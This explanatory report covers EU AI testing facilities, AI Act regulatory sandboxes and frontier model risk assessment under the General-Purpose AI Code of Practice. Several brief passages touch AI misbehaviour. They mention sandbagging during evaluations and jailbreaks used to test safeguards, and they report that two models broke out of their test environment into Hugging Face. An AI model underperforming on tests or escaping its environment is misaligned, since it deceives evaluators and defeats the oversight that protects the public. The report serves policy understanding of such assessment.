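# Sectoral AI testbeds and sandboxes and their relevance to frontier risk assessment

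## Testing a system in use and assessing a frontier model

Sectoral AI testbeds and sandboxes are schemes, funded or supervised by governments, in which companies try out AI products where people will use them, such as on a hospital ward, a farm or a factory floor. In frontier risk assessment, assessors judge whether one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day could cause or enable severe, large-scale harm, and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Governments now pay for both. Whether testbeds and sandboxes can help with frontier risk assessment depends on the difference between a product and the model that runs inside it, which everyday talk about "AI" tends to blur.

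### The system and the model inside it

Suppose a hospital buys a triage assistant for its emergency department. A nurse types in a new patient's complaint and vital signs. The assistant combines these with the patient's record and proposes an urgency category, which the nurse accepts or overrides. The assistant runs on a frontier language model that a large AI developer trained and rents to the company selling the assistant. That company supplies the rest: written instructions for the model, a connection to the hospital's records, a filter on the output and a screen for the nurse. Other customers of the developer use the same model to write software or draft contracts.

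EU law distinguishes AI systems from general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission's *Article 3* gives the definitions from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream systems. In *Recital 97*, from the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act, lawmakers explain that models are essential components of AI systems but need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. These additions can be very small. The European Commission reasons that an AI agent will typically count as a system because it will usually have some form of interface.

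In the example, the triage assistant is the system, its seller is a "downstream provider", the hospital is the "deployer", and the AI developer is the provider of the model. Legal duties depend on these roles. Point 5(d) of the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes emergency patient triage, so the seller will have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The developer has its own duties for the model, which still apply when the model is part of someone else's product.

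Supervision is also split between systems and models, though less neatly than before. National authorities oversee most systems, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the text of an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, the AI Office also supervises systems whose provider developed the underlying model. Exceptions include systems related to products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

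The distinction matters for testing because a fault can lie in either layer. If the assistant ranks a heart attack as a minor complaint, the model may have reasoned badly, or the seller's software may have cut off the last lines of the patient's record before the model received them. An observer in the emergency department sees the same wrong category in both cases.

### The steps of a sector test

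A sector test begins with the system's intended purpose. The AI Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The triage assistant might be intended for a trained nurse to use when triaging adults who arrive at an emergency department, with the nurse making the final decision. The purpose determines which patients and users belong in the test and what counts as an error.

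The next step is to turn the purpose into requirements. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to test high-risk systems before launch, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. One metric for the assistant could be under-triage, the share of patients who need immediate care but whom it places in a lower category. Suppose the seller and the hospital agree on a limit of 2%.

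The third step is to test the assistant in the setting where it will be used. The seller might start with stored records, then run the assistant silently alongside the nurses, and finally let them act on its suggestions. The Act permits temporary testing of this kind in real-world conditions before a product goes on the market. Healthcare is one of the fields with an EU testing facility, TEF-Health, which the European Commission says supports clinical validation and safety assessment.

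In an invented example, 1,000 patients in the test need immediate care, and the assistant under-ranks 12 of them. The failure rate is 1.2%, which is below the 2% limit, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.1%, so the true rate could still be above the limit. With 2,000 such patients and 24 errors, the rate is the same, but the interval narrows to between 0.8% and 1.8%, entirely below the limit. A probabilistic threshold is useful only if the parties agree in advance which of these two results would be good enough.

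Finally, the provider judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and decides whether to launch the product, change it or abandon it. A hospital would also want to know how often nurses under-rank patients without the assistant, since a 1.2% error rate is better than a baseline of 3% but worse than one of 0.5%.

Sector tests do take some misuse into account. The Act's category of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers uses outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. These are mistakes and shortcuts by people who are at the triage desk for ordinary reasons, such as a tired nurse who accepts every suggestion without reading it or a colleague who tries the assistant on small children.

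The duty to test in this way does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Sellers who test now do so to prepare, because customers expect it, or because older product law requires it.

### The steps of a frontier risk assessment

The most detailed public description of the second kind of assessment is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, to help companies comply with the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models. Its transparency and copyright chapters address all providers of these models, while the Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few companies whose models carry "systemic risk",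 the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

The number of companies covered is somewhat uncertain. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs of the drafting group assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the chapter. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to adjust it.

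Signatories, the companies that sign up to the Code, begin with threat scenarios. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. They also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, they write scenarios showing how the harm might occur and trace the pathways that lead to it. For the model inside the triage assistant, one scenario might involve a small group with some scientific training that wants to build a biological weapon and asks the model for help with the steps it cannot manage alone. The group in this scenario includes no nurses and does not use the hospital's software.

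The signatory then tests whether the model has the capabilities the scenario requires. Suitable methods include question sets, practical tasks, red teaming (in which people deliberately try to make a model fail or break its rules) and human uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without the model's help. A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability unless the testers have tried hard to raise it, so the chapter sets a standard for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. Testers may retrain the model, rewrite prompts, or give the model tools or more computing time. Their elicitation must at least match the skill of the misuse actors in the scenario and the software in which the developer expects customers to use the model. They must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability because it is being tested.

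This work needs access that hospital staff would not have. As appropriate, evaluation teams receive the model's chain of thought (its internal reasoning text) and the version with the fewest safeguards, sometimes called a "helpful-only" model. The chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Independent external evaluators must also take part, unless the company cannot find qualified ones despite an early search, or the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

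Signatories next test the safeguards, which include training the model to refuse certain requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. Under Appendix 3.3 of the chapter, they examine whether these measures work as planned, whether people have circumvented them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. They test under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse) and retraining that removes the refusals. In their report to the AI Office, they compare the risk with the safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model.

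The signatory uses these materials to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The AI Act defines risk in general as the combination of the two, so this is formally the same quantity as in the hospital. But the seller of the triage assistant counts errors among real patients, whereas the signatory relies on scenarios, test scores and expert judgement, because nobody can count biological attacks per thousand uses of a model. The Code accepts either a numerical range or a word such as "moderate" or "critical".

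Each signatory then decides for itself whether the model's risk is acceptable. It compares the model with risk tiers it has defined in advance, mainly in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It adds a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation or safeguards that may later fail. If the risk is acceptable, the signatory may proceed. Otherwise, it must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it as necessary, strengthen the safeguards and assess the risk again. It sends its reasoning to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the time the model goes on the market.

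### Monitoring after release

Assessment continues after release, and this later monitoring is the part most similar to testing a system in use. Signatories gather information on what the model does once people use it, for example through user feedback, incident forms, rewards for reporting faults, and studies with outside researchers. A signatory that also sells AI systems containing its own model must monitor the model as part of those systems. Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as no riskier than one already assessed.

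The company must revise its Model Report after certain events, including a material change in how customers build the model into their systems, a serious incident, and any development that undermines the external validity of the earlier tests (the degree to which their results hold outside the test environment). For its most capable models, the company updates the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

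A company must report a serious incident within a fixed time of learning that its model was involved. It has two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health. If a patient died because the model in the triage assistant misjudged the case, the developer would have 10 days after learning of the model's part in the death. The developer may well not know unless the hospital or the seller tells it, so signatories have to tell their customers which channels to use to report incidents.

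### Two different questions

Sector testers measure how often a product fails in its intended use among a known population of users and patients, whereas frontier risk assessors look for the limit of what anyone could make a model do. A single capable and determined person may be enough to reach that limit.

The two answers can conflict. A model could make very few triage errors in a hospital and still give real help to an attacker who reaches it through another product. The same scientific knowledge might even explain both results. A weaker model could be unsafe for triage and also useless to an attacker.

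A frontier assessor has to consider what a model might do unasked, as well as what people might ask of it, because loss of control requires no malicious user. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

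The separation is also incomplete in the other direction. The signatories of the Code recognise that their chapter applies to models and not to systems, but they accept that an assessment should cover, as far as they can foresee, the software around the model and the computing power available to it. Some systemic risks also grow with a model's reach. One example is harmful manipulation, which could in principle show up in ordinary conversations with users, where a field test might detect it.

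### The Code and the public assessors in late 2026

The Code is still voluntary, but the obligations behind it are now enforceable. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The deadline for models released before 2 August 2025 is 2 August 2027 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

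Companies and officials are still working out what parts of the Code mean in practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) provides a legal analysis and a detailed checklist for a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk.

Three public bodies do most of the relevant frontier work. The EU AI Office receives the Model Reports and enforces the rules. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models and studies their safeguards, but it has no regulation to enforce. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluates models for capabilities that affect national security, largely through voluntary agreements with developers.

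### Three kinds of transfer

A sector test leaves behind a finding, a way of measuring, and a group of people with equipment and access. Any one of these could be useful for frontier risk assessment without the others.

Result transfer means that a frontier assessor uses what a sector test found. For the triage assistant, the finding might be the 1.2% rate of under-triage, or that the model invents a test result when the record is incomplete. The assessor can use the finding only if the tester reports the exact model version, its instructions and its safeguards, and shows that the failure arose in the model rather than in the software around it. Someone also has to connect the behaviour to a threat scenario. The best evidence of result transfer would be a risk estimate or release decision that changed because of a field finding.

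The Code's rule for reusing results gives an idea of how demanding such a step should be. A signatory may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed only if it foresees no materially different risk scenario, the new model scores no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and no other known difference would materially increase the risk. This rule applies a conclusion about one model to another, and the chapter has no equivalent for applying a conclusion about a product to the model inside it.

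Method transfer means that a frontier assessor borrows a method of measurement and uses it to collect new data. A hospital might assign some shifts to work with an AI assistant and others to work without it, then compare the errors. An assessor could use the same design in a human uplift study, comparing novices who attempt a laboratory task with and without a frontier model. The assessor would not use the hospital's error rate. Strong evidence that a method transfers would be a frontier study that used it and either detected something existing tests had missed or measured something more reliably than they did. A general resemblance between two designs is much weaker evidence, because a method that works with cooperative nurses may fail when participants have to imitate an attacker.

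Capacity transfer means using a sector test's staff, facilities, legal agreements or access for a frontier assessment. These resources are needed, and the chairs of the Code's drafting group backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. Under the Code, external evaluators need significant expertise in the relevant risk, experience of evaluating models, and proper information security. A clinical testing site may have excellent physicians and a good ethics procedure but lack anyone who has evaluated a model for biological risk, or a room where a developer would let it run a version of the model without safeguards. A completed frontier evaluation by such a site would be strong evidence of capacity transfer. A contract to carry one out would be weaker but still real evidence, and a brochure listing AI safety among the site's services would be very weak evidence.

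## How the EU's testing and experimentation facilities work

The EU's testing and experimentation facilities (TEFs) are four networks where companies can try out nearly finished AI products before selling them. The EU and its member states share the cost. TEF-Health covers medicine, agrifoodTEF covers farming and food, AI-MATTERS covers manufacturing, and CitCom.ai covers cities. Test sites include hospitals, experimental farms, pilot production lines and a city's cycle paths.

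The projects run for five years. ITA's *AI MATTERS* lists the manufacturing network as running from 1 January 2023 to 31 December 2027, and Lhoas (2024), in *AI for Smart cities*, gives the same dates for CitCom.ai. The official launch was in Copenhagen in June 2023, and the organisers planned to open for business as early as January 2024.

### Money and structure

Each network has a budget of €40 million to €60 million, and the European Commission puts the total at over €220 million. Half comes from the EU's Digital Europe programme, which pays for putting digital technology into use. The other half comes from national or regional governments, other EU funds and the partners' own resources, according to the European Digital Innovation Hubs, a separate EU network that advises local businesses. TEF-Health's *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, which reproduces the Commission's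 2022 answers to applicants, lists planned EU funding of €30 million each for health, farming and manufacturing and €20 million for cities. Matching funds double this €110 million to €220 million, or about €11 million per sector per year over five years.

Little of this money went into new sites. The Commission wanted to upgrade existing facilities, and the grants cover staff, software and equipment such as robots, but not buildings. A TEF is therefore a consortium of hospitals, universities, research institutes and testing laboratories that offer services under a common name. Its main centres, called nodes, may work with smaller sites such as individual test farms. CitCom.ai had 15 sites and 29 testing zones by February 2026 (Schaj and Coelho, 2026, *Citcom and the case for AI Testing Facilities*).

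A fifth project, CoordinaTEF, connects the four networks. According to Adra's *CoordinaTEF*, the project's main task is to find problems that the networks share and help them develop joint solutions, so that they do not duplicate work. The call text published by Ideal-ist also gave it the jobs of advising the networks on how to stay in business and regularly collecting and analysing their performance indicators. However, Trust-IT Services' *Building Smarter Cities* reports that users still see the TEFs, the innovation hubs and the EU's AI computing centres as separate entry points.

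### Technology Readiness Levels 6 to 8

The TEFs accept products at Technology Readiness Levels 6 to 8. The scale, which NASA devised for space technology, runs from 1, where scientists have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the finished system has been shown to work in normal operation. At level 6, developers have demonstrated the technology in a relevant environment. At level 7, they have demonstrated a prototype in an operational environment, and at level 8 the system is complete and qualified.

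The triage assistant from the previous section might reach level 6 when it works on realistic patient records in a mock emergency department. It would reach level 7 after a demonstration in a working department, and level 8 once the final version had passed its tests. A product that has been tested only in a laboratory is too early for a TEF, and one that is ready to buy belongs with the innovation hubs, which help users try out mature technology before they invest. Participants in a webinar run by the European Digital Innovation Hubs said that a central challenge is judging when a company is mature enough for full TEF validation.

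Readiness levels describe the product and do not measure the capabilities of a model inside it. An assistant at level 6 may contain a language model that millions of people already use elsewhere.

### A customer's path through TEF-Health

Suppose a small European company sells the triage assistant and wants TEF-Health to test it. The company registers on the network's online portal and applies to an open call. Under one TEF-Health call, staff check the company's eligibility and evaluate its application, then match the company with a suitable service. Under a Portuguese TEF-Health call, applicants chose and ranked up to three services themselves.

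In TEF-Health's *Eligibility declarations*, the applicant confirms that it is established in an EU member state, that its shares belong only to legal persons incorporated in the EU, and that it can pay whatever the discount does not cover. A start-up with an American investor could fail the second requirement, although conditions vary between calls.

Each node keeps a price list for its country. Larger companies pay the listed rate, while small and medium-sized ones get a large discount or, under some calls, pay nothing. The discount counts as state aid, which EU law restricts. If the test had a list price of €30,000 and the seller received an 80% discount (both figures are invented), it would pay €6,000 and receive a certificate for €24,000 of aid. The other networks work similarly. Reply's *AI-Matters* mentions discounts of up to 100%, and agrifoodTEF requires its Austrian customers to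 declare small subsidies before they receive its aid.

The company and the testing institution then negotiate a contract, which the portal generates from a template. They also need a test plan. LNE, the French national testing laboratory and a partner in three of the networks, offers help writing one. Its subsidised services include simulations, virtual reality tests, physical trials and checks of an algorithm against a database. The Commission suggested that end users could help define the scenarios, protocols and metrics. For the triage assistant, this would mean asking emergency nurses which errors matter most. The Commission left each consortium to propose its own test method.

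A trial may involve no patients. In one service from the Swedish node of TEF-Health, researchers evaluate a company's model on external datasets inside a secure virtual environment. Other trials take place in a working institution. TEF-Health (2026) describes a two-month pilot in which the company Health Force tried its software for administrative tasks with ULS Coimbra, a Portuguese public health provider.

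At the end, the customer receives a report. A company that uses the Swedish service can show its report to others as evidence of the model's performance. Under a French data-analysis service, TEF-Health delivers the program code and a report with conclusions and recommendations within 60 days. Both sides then fill in an evaluation form, and the network passes combined figures to the Commission and the national funders.

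The company keeps the intellectual property it brings and any it creates during the test. Its datasets stay under its control, and TEF-Health does not redistribute them without explicit consent. National health datasets also stay with the bodies that hold them. The developer of the language model is not a party to the contract between the testing institution and the seller, so the testers would normally have only the access to the model that the seller has bought.

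The facilities publish only totals and selected stories. TEF-Health groups countries into bands on its statistics page because an exact count for one country could identify the company behind it. agrifoodTEF is somewhat more open. It says its partners are building a shared collection of datasets created during tests, although those who produced the data keep control of them. The network has also reviewed ten of its ethical and legal services, using customer feedback, workshops and the developers' own assessments. The review covered the quality of the services rather than the safety of the products, and the reviewers warned against generalizing statistically from the findings.

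### Two documented tests

The more detailed of two published accounts comes from AI-MATTERS. CASP, a company that makes production-planning software, wanted to test an AI module that divides tasks among several robots and adjusts the plan when conditions change. It used a service in which testers coordinate robots with connected equipment such as sensors. Futurium's *From Testing to Deployment*, an article on the Commission's online discussion platform, gives five results:

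- Reconfiguring the system took 5.5 hours for minor adjustments, compared with one to two months before.
- The robots avoided collisions in 100% of cases.
- The system used 85% of the available resources.
- Motion planning was 96% accurate.
- The system was available for 100% of the test period.

These measurements are useful for a factory manager, but an outsider cannot tell how strong they are because the article does not give the number of runs, the length of the test or the definition of accuracy. It is also unclear whether the earlier one to two months refers to minor adjustments or to larger changes. The number of runs matters most for the collision result. If the robots had completed 30 runs without a collision, then at the 95% confidence level the true collision rate could still be almost 10%. After 3,000 runs without a collision, the upper limit would be about 0.1%.

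The second test took place in Mechelen, a Belgian city that wanted safer cycle paths. The city invited companies to test their products in real conditions through a public procurement competition linked to CitCom.ai. One of them, XenomatiX, mapped more than 50 kilometres of cycling infrastructure with its XenoBike system, which combines cameras with lidar (distance measurement by laser). According to Futurium's *Rethinking AI for Cities through CitCom.ai*, the city can use the data to decide which stretches need maintenance first.

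This shows that the equipment can cover a real network of paths and produce something the city wants, but Futurium gives no error rate or comparison with a human inspection, so it is unclear how many defects the system missed. In May 2026, a reader, Remy Wehrung, asked below the article how the testers had designed their validation protocols and which groups of users had taken part. Thomas De Meester of imec, a Belgian research institute that belongs to CitCom.ai, replied in July. He referred readers to the service catalogue and argued that the most valuable outcome is often a better understanding of whether a product is fit for purpose, but he did not describe the Mechelen protocol.

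Neither account describes a failure that someone could trace to a model, and a frontier risk assessor would need such a failure to reuse the result.

### How many services and customers

The networks count different things. The latest figures for TEF-Health come from its live statistics page, *Impact*; those for agrifoodTEF come from Fontana and Kardeby's project report, *D2.12*; and those for CitCom.ai come from a presentation by Schaj and Coelho.

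| Network | Latest public count | What it covers | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEF-Health | 158 (August 2026) | Services under a signed contract, finished or not | 100 |
| agrifoodTEF | Over 450 (December 2025) | Services negotiated with customers | No public figure |
| CitCom.ai | Over 180 (February 2026) | Experiments | No public figure |
| AI-MATTERS | No public figure | | No public figure |

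These numbers can't meaningfully be added together, because a negotiated service may never take place and one experiment may involve several services. They do show that activity started late. agrifoodTEF had activated only about 20 digital services by the end of 2024, and Fontana and Kardeby describe 2025 as the year when delivery to customers grew rapidly.

TEF-Health gives the most detail. Small and medium-sized companies make up 95% of the customers whose size it has recorded, and 23 of its 158 services were provided across a national border. Products gained an average of 0.9 readiness levels per service, although TEF-Health does not explain who judges the level before and after. Dividing the planned €60 million by 158 gives about €380,000 per service. This is a rough upper estimate of the cost, because the money also paid for setting up the network and has to last until the end of 2027.

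Official reviews add little. The list of achievements in the European Commission's *The Digital Europe Programme* (2025), which summarises an interim evaluation, credits the innovation hubs with over 29,000 services, but for the TEFs it records only that four exist and what they offer. European reviewers also examined CitCom.ai in Stockholm in May 2026. Valencia Innovation Capital's *Valencia Strengthens Its Role in Urban AI Innovation* (2026) describes the experiments that the Valencian partners presented there but not the reviewers' conclusions. Customer satisfaction is easier to measure, and agrifoodTEF (2025) has customers rate the efficiency, quality and user-friendliness of its service from 1 to 10 on a feedback form.

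### How many tests involved language models

No network publishes the number of tests that involved language models or other general-purpose models. The published examples suggest that such tests are a minority. TEF-Health's cases include heart-signal analysis, the prediction of urinary tract infections, breathing tracking and a robotic arm support. At the Stockholm review, the Valencian partners presented image analysis of damage after emergencies, route planning for non-urgent ambulances and the detection of unusual water use. FBK's *AI for manufacturing* (2026) describes a recent AI-MATTERS case in which researchers used mathematical verification methods to check a platform for programming industrial robots. Some of TEF-Health's office products, such as Health Force's administrative software or a platform for hospital purchasing, could well contain a language model, but their short descriptions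 do not mention one.

In the introduction to its *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025* (2026), the European Commission promises to upgrade existing testing facilities so that they can validate generative AI applications. The €87.3 million package for this also covers several other aims, including AI in health and public administration.

The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Implementing Decision amending Implementing Decision C(2025) 1839* (2026) has since broadened the plan, changing a call for testing generative AI applications into a call for an "Apply AI" facility with an indicative budget of €16 million. The new facility will test all kinds of AI, including generative AI, in sectors that the four networks do not cover. Applications to the call are due in 2027. The facility will accept generative AI products at the same readiness levels as the existing TEFs, so it will still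 test applications that have a purpose and users.

### The comparison with crash tests

At the launch, the organisers presented the TEFs as a "safety filter" between new technology and the public. In *Europe launches four large-scale AI test facilities* (2023), FBK, the Italian research foundation that coordinates agrifoodTEF, compares them to Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests new cars. The comparison is fair in one respect, because both use specialists with expensive equipment to test products in realistic conditions before most people encounter them.

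TEFs differ from Euro NCAP more than they resemble it. Euro NCAP rates cars with a common public protocol and publishes the results, even when they are poor. Its members can also sponsor a test of a car whose manufacturer has not asked for one. A TEF tests only products that companies bring to it, under a plan agreed with the customer, and the results generally stay with that customer. A company whose product performs badly can keep the report private and still sell the product, provided that it meets the law's other requirements. Buyers therefore cannot use TEF results to compare two triage assistants in the way that car buyers can use Euro NCAP's star ratings.

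TEFs are not licensing bodies either, and the Commission told applicants not to see them as replacements for certification bodies. The two do overlap in some places. LNE lists certification of AI processes among its subsidised services, and TEF-Health's partners at launch included certification bodies. TEFs can also support the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, where an authority supervises the work.

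A better argument for the TEFs is that they widen access to testing. Futurium's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities* stresses that start-ups and smaller companies often cannot afford realistic test sites or regulatory advice. A ten-person company, for example, has no hospital ward in which to test its product. TEF-Health's customer figures suggest that the subsidy does reach small firms. These companies can then correct faults before launch, even if nobody else reads the test report. But this gives the public much less assurance than a mandatory check would, because products can reach the market without going through a TEF.

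### Funding after 2027

The TEFs' grants are temporary, although FBK described the facilities in 2023 as permanent. The Commission required every applicant to present a business plan for after EU funding ends, and it guaranteed smaller companies free services only for the lifetime of the funded project. The current work programme is the last under the EU's 2021–2027 budget.

The networks are still working out how to replace the money. agrifoodTEF lists its test datasets among the assets that might help support it. Fontana and Kardeby write that the network can now plan around actual customer demand instead of its partners' forecasts. But much of that demand was at subsidised prices. Without a new subsidy, small companies would have to pay the full list price, and nobody has published evidence on how many would.

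Some public money will go to newer facilities. The Apply AI facility will run for two to three years, with the EU paying half of the costs and member states up to half. Existing TEFs may apply, but the facility is for other sectors, and it too must develop a business model for when public funding ends. CORDIS's *AI Testing and Experimentation Facility (TEF) for the energy sector* lists a call for an energy-sector TEF under the EU's research programme. For the next EU budget, the Commission has proposed a European Competitiveness Fund with a digital section that would help bring research into use. It is not yet clear whether the four networks will receive any of that money.

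Where the facilities' future income comes from will also affect what they test. A TEF that depends on fees has to offer what product companies will buy, and a seller of triage software has little reason to pay for a study of whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

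## How AI Act regulatory sandboxes work and whether frontier models can enter them

An AI regulatory sandbox is a time-limited scheme in which a company develops and tests an AI system under a public authority's supervision and an agreed plan. The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one. Staff at a testing and experimentation facility can show the seller of a triage assistant how well its product works, but not whether a regulator will accept it. The seller can turn to a sandbox for that.

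Regulators use sandboxes in many fields besides AI, and sometimes exempt participants from specific legal requirements. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), EU member states agreed common principles for all sandboxes on 4 December 2026. The Commission had proposed them in September, and Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the non-binding proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. In the AI Act's own sandboxes, however, the authority explains the Act's requirements to participants rather than waiving them, and does not fine participants who follow its guidance in good faith.

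### Who can take part

Article 57 of the Act creates the sandboxes, and Article 58 leaves the conditions of entry to an implementing regulation, which sets detailed rules under an existing law. The best guide to these conditions is the European Commission's December 2025 draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025). It would admit any public or private provider, or prospective provider, whose application relates to an AI system. The system must not yet be on the market or in use, unless the company is about to modify it substantially. A provider may apply together with a deployer, so the seller of the triage assistant and the hospital could enter as partners.

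The authority then chooses among the eligible applicants. It considers why the project needs a sandbox, how much regulators could learn from it, its public benefit, its maturity and economic viability, and how innovative the system is. The authority has three months to decide, and rejected applicants can appeal. Small and medium-sized companies get priority and take part for free, unless their project causes exceptional costs. Larger companies may have to pay a fee proportionate to the costs. A company with no office in the EU always pays a fee and needs a representative who is liable for its participation.

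These criteria suit a scheme meant to resolve legal doubts, but they make the systems in a sandbox an unrepresentative sample of AI products. Nobody could use those systems to estimate how often AI products fail.

### The plan and the test

The company and the authority next agree on a sandbox plan. Under the draft, the plan must describe the system, set an end date, state the project's objectives and activities, and list the legal requirements the project will cover. It must also indicate whether the system processes personal data and, where necessary, include safeguards and a procedure for serious incidents. For the triage assistant, the plan might cover accuracy and human oversight but leave out cybersecurity. The company must still comply with any EU law that the authority does not supervise in the sandbox.

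During the project, the authority gives guidance and support to help identify risks, especially to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to check whether the measures against them work. Article 57 prescribes no metric, sample size or test method and does not require the authority to run tests itself, so the company or a partner would normally do the measuring. The Commission's draft directs authorities to involve the testing and experimentation facilities, and authorities may supervise sandbox projects there. For example, a TEF-Health hospital could provide the ward and nurses while the authority dealt with the legal questions.

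When a sandbox test involves real patients, Article 58 requires the authority and the company to agree on specific terms and safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, has simplified the paperwork by making the real-world testing plan part of the sandbox plan. Data protection authorities must help supervise the test when the system processes personal data.

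Data protection law restricts the reuse of personal data, such as emergency records that a hospital collected to treat patients. Article 59 lets a company in a sandbox use such data to develop, train and test a system that serves a substantial public interest in certain areas, including public health. The company must show that it needs the data to meet the requirements for high-risk systems and that anonymised or artificial data would not be enough. It must also work in a separate, protected environment, make no decisions about the patients based on this work, and delete the data afterwards. For a small company without its own records, this access could be worth more than the legal advice.

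### Stopping a test, fines and liability

Suppose the seller runs the assistant silently alongside the nurses and finds that it ranks patients too low when their records contain another hospital's abbreviations. Article 57 requires adequate mitigation of any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights found this way. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority can suspend the test or the company's participation, temporarily or permanently, and must inform the AI Office. The authority also keeps all its ordinary supervisory powers.

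A company that follows its sandbox plan, the terms of participation and, in good faith, the authority's guidance will not be given an administrative fine for breaking the AI Act. The protection covers other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authorities responsible for them actively supervised the system and gave guidance on compliance. Without this protection, fines for breaking the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of global turnover. Those rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the protection has little value for now.

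Participants remain liable for any damage they cause to others. If a nurse accepts a wrong category during the test and the patient dies as a result, the family can still sue under ordinary liability law.

### Exit reports and annual reports

At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons learned. If the company asks, the authority also gives it written proof of the activities the company successfully carried out. Under the rule, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, market surveillance authorities and notified bodies (independent organisations that check certain products before sale) must take both documents "positively into account" and speed up their procedures to a reasonable extent.

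Under the Commission's draft, leaving a sandbox does not create a presumption that the system complies with the Act or count as approval to sell it. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*, a summary of the draft, adds that neither document has the effect of a declaration of conformity, in which a provider formally takes responsibility for compliance.

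Exit reports could be useful to a frontier risk assessor, but the Act restricts who can read them. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the Commission and the European AI Board, which represents the member states, need the provider's agreement to see a report. A report can be published only if both the provider and the national authority explicitly agree. A company can therefore keep poor results from the public, as it can after a TEF test, but in a sandbox at least one regulator will have seen them.

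Some information reaches the AI Office without the company's consent. National authorities must notify the Office of suspensions and, starting one year after their sandbox opens, send it annual reports. The reports cover progress, incidents, lessons learned and recommendations, including possible changes to the Act. Authorities must also publish the reports, or abstracts of them, online. If a sandbox opens on the legal deadline of 2 August 2027, the authority must start reporting in August 2028.

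Annual reports could help the AI Office spot a fault in a widely used model. If AI assistants at several hospitals invented test results and all ran on the same model, the Office could ask the model's developer about the problem. But Article 57 does not require exit reports or annual reports to name the underlying model or its exact version, so the pattern might go unnoticed.

### Real-world testing outside a sandbox

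A company can also test a high-risk system on real users without joining a sandbox. Under Article 60, it must submit a real-world testing plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The test may last up to six months and can be extended by another six. Test subjects must give informed consent, except in some law enforcement cases, and can withdraw at any time. Qualified staff must oversee the test and be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. For example, a nurse must be able to overrule a triage assistant that puts a patient with chest pain in a low-urgency category.

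Under Article 60, the authority is much less involved than in a sandbox. It can carry out inspections, and it receives reports of serious incidents and of the final outcome, but it neither helps the company understand the law nor writes an exit report. Article 60 also offers no protection from fines. In a sandbox, the authority may let a real-world test run beyond the usual time limit. Sandboxes are open to innovative AI systems in general, whereas Article 60 covers only high-risk ones.

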